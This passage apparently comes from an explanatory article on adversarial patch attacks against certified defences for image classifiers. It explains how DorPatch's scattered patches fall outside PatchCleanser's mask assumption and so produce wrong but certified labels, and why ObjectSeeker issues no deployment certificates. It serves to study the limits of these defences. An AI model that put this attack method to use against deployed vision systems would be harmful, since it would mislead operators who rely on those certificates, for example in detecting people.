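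These experiments have limits. He and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each photograph and had the classifier's weights. When the patch covered 6% of the image, only 45.3% of the attacks also worked on a different classifier. They tested only classifiers, although they expect the attack can be extended to other models. ObjectSeeker's design also offers no guarantee against pieces scattered over a person's whole body, since a mask that hid them all would hide the person. The lack of a guarantee does not mean that such an attack would succeed.

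### Why the theorem still holds

PatchCleanser's theorem assumes that one of its masks covers every pixel the attacker changed. No mask covers all the pixels DorPatch changed, so the theorem does not apply to the attacked photograph and DorPatch does not disprove it. A patch can violate this assumption even when its total area is within the assumed limit, as it was in the table.

The wrong certificates occur because the check runs without the correct label, as it must in a deployed system. He et al. count an image as certified if the classifier gives the same label under every pair of masks, even if that label is wrong.

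If PatchCleanser's masked predictions agree on an image it receives, that proves only that adding another patch of the assumed size could not change its answer. The same guarantee holds for a DorPatch image, but there the answer is already wrong.

To conclude that the answer is also correct, the defender needs two further assumptions. The first is that the image contains at most one patch, and that it fits under a mask. One of the masked images is then free of the attack, and the classifier gave the same label there. The second is that the classifier is right on that masked image. The defender cannot verify either assumption by looking at the received image. MRCert also relies on the first assumption.

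Certified accuracy is measured on clean test images, so it is not the probability that a certified answer in deployment is correct. An attacker who submitted only DorPatch images like those in the table would get wrong but certified answers about three quarters of the time.

ObjectSeeker avoids false certificates of this kind because it issues no certificates in deployment. Its check needs the true box around each object, which a camera image doesn't include. The operator receives a list of boxes with no indication of which people the guarantee covers.
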